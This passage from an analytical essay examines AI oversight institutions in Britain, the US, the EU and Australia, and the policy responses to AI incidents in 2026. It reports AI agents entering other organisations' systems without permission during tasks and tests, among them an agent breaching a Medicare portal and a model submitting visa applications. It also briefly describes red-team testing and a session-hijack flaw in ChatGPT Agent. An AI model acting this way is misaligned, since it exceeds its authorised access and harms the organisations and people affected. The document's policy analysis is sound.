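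Britain's institute has money and experience but little legal protection. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election, but this was an easy test of whether it could survive a change of government. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, and the new ministers wanted more oversight than the government that founded the institute. More than two years after the election, Parliament still had not passed those rules, which fits Elster's argument that people rarely settle hard questions when nothing forces them to.

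Even a supportive government can disrupt an institution. After Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, he reorganised the department that housed the institute. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the change to take 12 months, or about three generations of leading AI models, and asked ministers to make sure the institute kept its momentum. In September Burnham's government made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, its vice-chair and the security adviser to his AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The appointment and the extra £120 million suggest the institute still has strong support at the top of government, though such support depends on who is prime minister.

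The American institute faced the hardest test when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he returned to office. It still exists as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but with a different purpose.

The staff numbers need care because the finding that organisations with more than 50 permanent employees cease to exist less often came from international organisations, whose staff work for many governments at once. The British institute and the EU AI Office both pass that mark, but they are units inside larger organisations, so a minister or commissioner can move their employees to other work without closing either body. Of the five bodies, the two that resemble international organisations have little or no staff of their own, and the network has too little structure to count as an organisation in those datasets.

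### The renamings of 2025

Both national institutes dropped "safety" from their names within five months of each other. The renamings are a small test of whether bodies that ministers can easily change will adapt and survive, or continue to exist without doing real oversight.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) says the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and leave bias and free speech to others. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* connected the change with Britain's refusal that same week to sign an international statement on inclusive and ethical AI, and took both as hints that the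 government would now pursue innovation with fewer restraints.

Rost argues more carefully that the institute lost part of its purpose. Political decisions changed its mandate twice in 15 months, and nobody asked Parliament to approve the changes. Harms such as discrimination fell outside the mandate. People worried about those harms had less reason to think the institute served their concerns, so it lost potential defenders.

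The evidence that the institute adapted is stronger. Kyle told Parliament that the government's economic plans for AI were impossible unless it could reduce the risks (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In a letter about the institute, DSIT, the science and technology department that Kyle headed, also warned that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute's research list still includes whether models behave as intended, whether people can control them, whether they can copy themselves, and how they influence human opinions. Most of that is what people meant by "safety" in 2023. The new name probably helped the institute continue this work, because few politicians in any party will campaign against national security.

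In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and guard American companies against burdensome rules abroad.

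CAISI adapted, in the sense that it kept its place in NIST and its working relations with the main American developers, and went on finding flaws in their models. But its mandate now includes defending American companies, which makes some of its results harder to believe. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than American ones and were easier for attackers to hijack. The tests may have been sound, but CAISI will have trouble persuading other governments of that.

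Important decisions have also moved elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Elected politicians should make the largest choices, so it is not necessarily a failure if technical staff advise and the White House decides. But under that arrangement, CAISI's survival is poor evidence of its authority.

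The two cases suggest that a body without a statute can survive a change of government by doing what the new government wants. British ministers wanted something close to what the institute already did, while American officials wanted a bigger change and no law prevented them from making it.

### The EU's postponement

The EU's rules are much harder to change, because only legislation can change them, but the EU did so in 2026. Under the original AI Act, duties for high-risk systems would have applied from August 2026. These systems can seriously affect someone's life, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. For AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices, the date was August 2027. An amendment in a package called the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

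There were good practical reasons for the delay. European standards bodies had repeatedly missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies need to comply. National governments, which enforce most of the high-risk rules, were late too. Rost cites a count in which 14 of the 27 had named no enforcement authority by the deadline. If the duties had taken effect on schedule, a company in one country might have faced an inspector with no agreed standard to apply, while its competitor in a neighboring country faced no inspector. Early cases like that could have discredited the whole law. The EU also made the change through its normal legislative procedure, so it had the same kind of democratic approval as the Act.

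Others can reasonably see the postponement as the start of a retreat. Companies and the US government had been lobbying against the Act, and Rost notes claims that American pressure influenced the EU's priorities. The delay wasted some of the money that companies had spent preparing early and rewarded those that had waited, so more may wait at the next deadline. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring system in 2027 will also have fewer protections than legislators intended in 2024.

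The amendment did not postpone the duties on makers of general-purpose models, which are the AI Office's main responsibility, so the delay affected the Office less than the headlines implied. It should be clear by the end of 2027 whether delaying the high-risk rules was useful. If the standards are ready and national inspectors are at work by then, it was. A second postponement for the same reasons would be strong evidence that the deadlines are no longer credible.

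Latin American constitutions that were often amended tended to last, though some lost their limits on presidents in the process. The EU's amendment changed dates but kept most of the duties.

### How technical work earns authority

A testing institute with no legal powers can still gain influence if companies and ministers need its results. In Britain, a developer typically gives the institute a model before release. The testers try to get round the model's safeguards or make it help with something dangerous, such as an attack on a computer network, and report their findings to the developer. The institute later publishes more general results. In its annual report, the institute's former parent department says that more than 30 advanced models have been tested and that there are access agreements with the major developers, but it does not describe the terms (DSIT, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence*,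 an answer to a parliamentary question, Britain's AI minister said the testers had found a large number of vulnerabilities (Narayan, 2026).

Companies do act on such findings. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick for misleading the AI could have taken over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse in response to tests by the British institute.

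This is what Suchman calls pragmatic legitimacy. OpenAI wanted to know about those flaws and had good reason to fix them. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* goes further and credits the institute with helping companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but it gives no example of a company that held back a model it wanted to release. Until there is such a case, nobody can tell how much authority the institute has when acting on its findings would cost a company money.

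Ministers also rely on the institute. In September 2026, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that, according to the institute's published tests, the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most of the newest models were ahead of that trend. A company may ignore the institute's findings, but it will have to comply with laws that ministers write partly because of them. In the same statement, Narayan listed the institute among the organisations that had reported AI agents acting beyond what their operators intended. Incidents of its own can damage trust in a safety tester, but hiding one would have damaged that trust far more.

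The institute's software may be its best protection. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, now use Inspect, its free set of tools for testing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest making Inspect the industry standard. They also want the institute to help set the requirements that private testing firms must meet before they check AI for hospitals, power companies and other essential services. A separate body would certify the firms. These changes would give many organisations a reason to defend the institute, but they would also make its researchers more like regulators. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that politicians would first have to widen the institute's mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

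Technical skill has limits as a source of authority. Rost points out that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove it lacks one. The public may also blame the testers for harms they had no power to stop. In an exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. The institute had no way to block Grok, whatever its tests found, but Dodds reasonably asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister answered that some of the images were already illegal and that talks about further policy were continuing.

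Good research does not guarantee good relations with Parliament either. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting. The date offered fell when its members were away. This is a small matter, and the institute had a busy summer, but a body without a statute depends on legislators to speak up for it.

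### Dependence on access

Critics of the British model have long argued that testers who need a company's permission cannot be fully independent of that company. An institute that embarrasses a developer may lose access to the developer's next model, so it has a reason to soften its reports or keep quiet when a company refuses access, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if it did. Rost rates the British arrangement as failing on the power to correct or halt a system, and adds that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament when a company declines to share a model.

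In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute lost access to new models because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them until US agencies had reviewed them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

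The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Trump administration had then reversed the request. The same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the gap at 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take its access for granted.

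The 17-day gap did little lasting damage, and de Zoete publicly acknowledged the missing model, which is some evidence that testers would not hide a refusal. The quick reversal may even show that the institute's work matters to someone in Washington. But a longer gap would be serious, as a similar loss was for the International Bauxite Association, which did not survive it. New models appear every few months, and public testing tools cannot replace access to the models themselves.

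A British law could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. Testing those models would then no longer depend on companies' goodwill. The law would not help with a model that a company offers only to American customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, and companies might respond to strict rules by releasing their products later in Britain. The EU has the same problem because its powers are strongest once a model is on the European market, so it may learn about a dangerous model after other countries do.

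The government also has a financial tie to AI companies. The package that gave the institute £120 million also founded an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is not a regulator, and cheap access to good models will help its scientists. But a government that accepts gifts this large from two companies will find it a little harder to be strict with them, or at least to convince others that it is.

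### Whether more declarations weaken the rest

The network and the UN panel have little access to lose. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi raises a different concern about such bodies and agreements. He thinks international AI governance suffers more from an excess of principles, declarations and advisory groups that nobody has to obey than from a lack of rules.

Governments promised cooperation on AI at Bletchley in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in 2025. The UN panel and Dialogue followed that August, and six months later 88 countries and international organisations adopted another non-binding declaration in New Delhi. Floridi compares issuing repeated declarations to printing money. In his view, an early declaration can set the agenda and express a real consensus, but by the tenth or twentieth, with no enforcement, each new one changes less behaviour and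 people begin to discount the next warning too. He thinks the public can end up worse off than with no declarations, because the appearance of protection reduces the pressure for real rules.

He does not object to every voluntary agreement. Some prepare the way for law, as decades of non-binding principles did for European data protection. Others take the place of law. He offers four signs that an agreement belongs to the useful kind:

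- It has an expiry date or a scheduled review.
- It describes itself as preparation for a binding agreement, with a timetable.
- It gives particular tasks to named parties.
- It requires some monitoring or reporting.

He thinks an agreement with none of these four is almost certainly a substitute for law, and that one with all four can still fail if governments lose interest. He finds that most well-known AI declarations fall short on this test. The Vienna resolution on the ozone layer would have done better because it set a target date for a binding protocol.

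The obvious objection is that new fields always start this way. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency 12 years after Hiroshima and needed another 11 to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Floridi answers that AI changes too fast to wait that long, and that powerful states and companies benefit from the confusion and will try to prolong it. He may be right, but his argument is mostly conceptual, and he does not measure whether companies or governments took later declarations less seriously than earlier ones.

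Some of the history since 2023 also counts against Floridi. In Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. California made such plans a legal duty for the largest developers in 2025, and the EU's code of practice contains a very similar provision. The voluntary promise may not have caused the law, but it gave legislators a model that companies had already accepted. Floridi accepts that such evidence could refute him if it showed that repeated declarations make binding agreements more likely. One state law and one code are too few to show that, and neither is an international treaty. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

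His four signs are useful even to someone who doubts the wider theory. The UN panel has a named task and reports every year, so it does better than a bare declaration. But it has no timetable leading to anything binding, and its support has weakened. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel may still prove useful in an emergency, as Wilkinson and colleagues would expect of an institution that already exists. Until then, governments could give it more weight without a treaty by promising to answer each annual report in writing by a fixed date.

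## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The intrusions did far less damage than the kind of disaster that spurs governments to act, but governments took them seriously. The US president signed an agreement with six AI companies, and the Australian prime minister promised a new regulator. It is less clear whether the incidents caused these responses, or whether either response will produce a lasting institution.

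### The incidents and their disclosure

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

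Australia had a pre-crisis institution for AI safety, but for more than a week nobody told it about the country's first incident of this kind. Before Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency already had guidelines on who should report an accident and to whom. Australia had no such guidelines for AI companies.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he still described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. Birkland's focusing events become known to everyone at once, but OpenAI knew about this breach about a month before the government did, and the delay became a separate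 grievance.

The other intrusions happened while companies were testing their models. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems around them were real, but had not tried to hide what they did. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

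| Date in 2026 | Incidents and disclosures | Political events |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | |
| 15 July | | Australia opens an Office of AI and plans legislation |
| 28 July | | AI company employees publish an open letter |
| From 30 July | Anthropic, Meta and Google disclose intrusions during tests | |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | |
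| 14 September | | President Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" |
| 24 September | The Medicare breach is public | Australia sets the terms of a review |
| 29 September | | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord |
| 15 October | | US task force adopts its charter |
| 10 November | | Australia announces plans for a regulator |
| 3 December | | White House announces deadlines under the accord |

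### A one-page accord

Some of the pressure on the US government came from inside the industry. In an open letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the call (Chen, 2026, *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*).

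The agreement that followed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was much milder. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Six companies signed the accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The one-page document sets out four layers of checks on the companies, including outside audits and reviews by independent board members, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", as quoted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

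Trump also said the accord was "almost like a constitution", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, began thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before the signing, a source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. He pitched the idea at the dinner, which was for China's president, and then drafted the text, according to the reports collected by Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Elster worried that drafters in turbulent times have little room for impartial argument, and the week or so between the idea and the signing left little time for any argument.

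Elster's objection to parliaments writing constitutions applies equally to a company that drafts its own rules. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, so its chief executive's enthusiasm for the American accord probably reflects how little the accord demands. A more charitable reading is that companies know best which controls they can set up quickly, and that they were more likely to accept a text written by one of their own.

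Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. Congress, the Democratic Party, the states and smaller developers had no reported part in the drafting. The signatories compete fiercely, but unlike the rivals whose agreement helped new constitutions, none of them will ever take over the government and have to decide whether to keep the accord. Some who might have joined a broader bargain wanted something different. Chen reports that 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to legislate on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competition.

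Trump calls the accord "morally binding", which means a company can break it without legal penalty. Basu notes that the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. On the day of the signing, Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

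### The task force and its deadlines

An AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, manages the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. In the task force's first action, taken before its first formal meeting, its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Gold (2026) explains in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that they were responding to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications.

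The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Members agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on the risks, and one of the vice chairs is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems. But members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

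On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to take three further steps by 31 December: each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will also have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

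These dates make the accord better than most of the declarations that Floridi criticises. It now assigns particular tasks to named companies and requires some monitoring, which are two of his four signs of a useful voluntary agreement. It still has no timetable for binding rules. It also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

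Little in this arrangement would protect it from a new president. The accord is a promise to the present administration, and the task force has no statutory basis. Changes of administration already endanger US agencies, which are much harder to end than a task force.

The changes inside the companies have a better chance of lasting. A safety team has colleagues who rely on it, and audit reports may become useful to people outside the company. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which would give future shareholders good reason to ask for an independent audit. But a company that pays its own auditor can narrow the auditor's task or choose a more agreeable firm the next year. If no government sets standards for auditors, the audits could continue for decades and reveal very little.

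### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out what binding rules might look like. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. This would give evaluators time to look for problems before the model could pass them on to its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

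Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes a regulator that ends up serving the companies it oversees, often by putting their competitors at a disadvantage. The concern is reasonable. A yearly compliance bill of $20 million would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. The largest companies would also have the most staff to advise the government on the rules, and evaluators who spend years inside a laboratory may come to share the views of its staff.

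The proposals would restrict Anthropic too, though. Only companies with very strong models would have to wait before using them in development, and a power to block training would mostly affect companies that can afford the largest training runs. A leading company might still benefit, because a rule that slows everyone equally helps it stay ahead. Whether the proposals would favor Anthropic therefore depends on their details rather than on Amodei's motives. Those details include whether small developers are exempt, who appoints the evaluators, and whether a newcomer could get approval as easily as Anthropic.

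Sacks had welcomed the accord, although the head of a large AI company reportedly drafted it. He could point out that a voluntary agreement imposes no costs on companies that stay out, so it cannot exclude competitors. But an accord that persuades Congress to do nothing would still benefit the largest companies by sparing them stricter rules.

Trump has gone back and forth on the risks of AI, but what he is willing to require of companies has changed less. He dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), and signed the accord 15 days later. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI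 needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The later statements are compatible, because someone can take a risk seriously and still believe that companies will manage it better than a regulator would. But they give companies little reason to expect a binding law soon.

### Australia's planned regulator

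Australia had started work on AI legislation before its government knew about the breach. In July, the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* announced an Office of AI in the prime minister's department and a set of national standards, which the government expected to put into law early in 2027. The standards dealt mainly with data centres' use of power and water and with protecting artists' work from AI companies. A list of safety priorities followed a week later. It covered a duty of care for digital services, privacy, workplaces, consumer risks and the government's own automated decisions, according to Fraser (2026). The list included neither a regulator for the most advanced models nor a duty to report incidents.

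Critics objected to the new office for opposite reasons. The Greens senator David Shoebridge complained that it would have no statutory powers, while the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, said it would create "more bureaucracy", SBS reported. Shoebridge also called for an independent AI regulator, according to the Augusta-Margaret River Times.

After OpenAI's disclosure, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a quick review of how the government had handled the breach. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked whether existing laws, reporting rules and penalties were adequate. Services Australia, whose staff had at first missed the email, was one of the agencies that worked on the review. The government has published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the agencies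 were frank about their mistakes.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations and announced that it would create an AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breached their safety duties, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The existing AI Safety Institute would test the models, which sensibly keeps testing separate from punishment.

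The recommendations are more cautious than the announcement. Under them, the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, and officials should explore changes to criminal law, including a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Bot Mutiny adds that Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have violated the planned laws.

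Staffing could be as difficult as the law. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from. If the regulator cannot hire them, it will have legal authority but still depend on the companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

The plan has an advantage over the American accord, because a regulator established by statute would be harder for a later government to remove. How much harder depends partly on which parties vote for the bill. Taylor has already objected to a much weaker office, and if Labor passes the bill with only the Greens' support, Taylor's party could treat the regulator as its opponents' project after a change of government.

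### What legislatures have done

Neither the US Congress nor the Australian parliament appears to have passed a law in response to the incidents by early December. The Australian government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. Australian legislators have been useful in other ways. A senator's request led to the release of the emails about the breach, and an OpenAI executive apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. Trump asked Congress to write the term "Super Intelligence" into law, which would rename the technology without regulating it.

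It is still early. Congress took about eight months to act after the sulfanilamide deaths, even though it already had a bill before it. The Medicare breach had been public for only about ten weeks when the White House announced its deadlines. But public attention fades after a shock, and if a bill arrives in the middle of 2027, legislators may be focused on something else.

### Did the incidents cause the response?

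Australia offers the better evidence, because its July plans serve as a rough baseline. They contained no regulator for advanced models and no duty to report incidents, and the November plans contained both. The Medicare breach is the obvious explanation for the reporting duty, since the government's main complaint was that nobody had told it. It explains the rest of the package less well. Bot Mutiny lists six duties that the government is considering for AI companies:

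- keeping models secure during development and use
- identifying and managing serious risks
- notifying the government of incidents quickly
- allowing independent evaluation
- publishing safety frameworks
- responding to updated standards

Quick notification directly addresses the breach, and security controls are closely related to it. The other measures could have appeared in almost any AI regulation proposal from the past three years. The thalidomide disaster similarly helped Senator Kefauver pass drug rules that were largely unrelated to it.

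Rising AI capability is a serious rival explanation for the proposed regulator. The intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) had already warned in June that AI could make assumptions about cyber risk outdated within months (iTnews, *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*). In October the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, called the threat "unprecedented" and said it had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80 per cent (The Straits Times, *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*, 2026). Given these warnings, the Australian government might have proposed a regulator even if the agent had never touched Medicare.

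The two explanations are also hard to separate because more capable agents cause both more incidents and more worry. Yet capability alone does not lead every government to adopt stricter rules, since the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties took effect on 27 July. The postponement is weak evidence about the effect of the incidents, because the EU had agreed to it before Anthropic, Meta and Google made their disclosures.

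In the United States, the timing makes it less likely that the incidents alone changed the president's mind. Anthropic had disclosed all four of its intrusions by 9 September, and Trump still used the word "hoax" five days later. The Medicare breach became public soon afterwards, but so did the industry's demands and Zuckerberg's proposal. The companies may have wanted the accord because it would calm the public and make a stricter law less likely. The incidents more clearly influenced the accord's content. The visa applications prompted the task force's first warning, and the December controls target models that enter systems unexpectedly.

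The congressional elections of 3 November are at most part of the explanation. Americans' concern about AI was rising quickly during the campaign, but the White House announced its deadlines a month after the vote. Electoral pressure is an even weaker explanation in Australia, where the next federal election is not due until 2028.

Drafts of the Australian bill from between 15 July and 10 September, if they become available, would show whether officials were already planning a regulator before they heard from OpenAI. Comparison with Canada and New Zealand, which received the same Five Eyes warning, could also help. If they adopt similar reporting duties on a similar schedule without a breach like Australia's, that would suggest rising capability was the main cause. If only Australia adopts such duties, the breach would seem the more likely main cause. Comparing two or three countries would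 not settle the question, but it would provide better evidence than Australia alone.

A researcher could test the lobbying explanation by comparing Zuckerberg's draft of the accord with the final text and reading the records of the meetings in between. A final text close to the draft would support the explanation, while changes that the government demanded after particular incidents would count against it. Researchers could also track what happens to the deadlines if no new intrusion makes the news for several months. Companies that keep paying for demanding audits during that time probably value them, while companies that let the work lapse were probably responding to the headlines.
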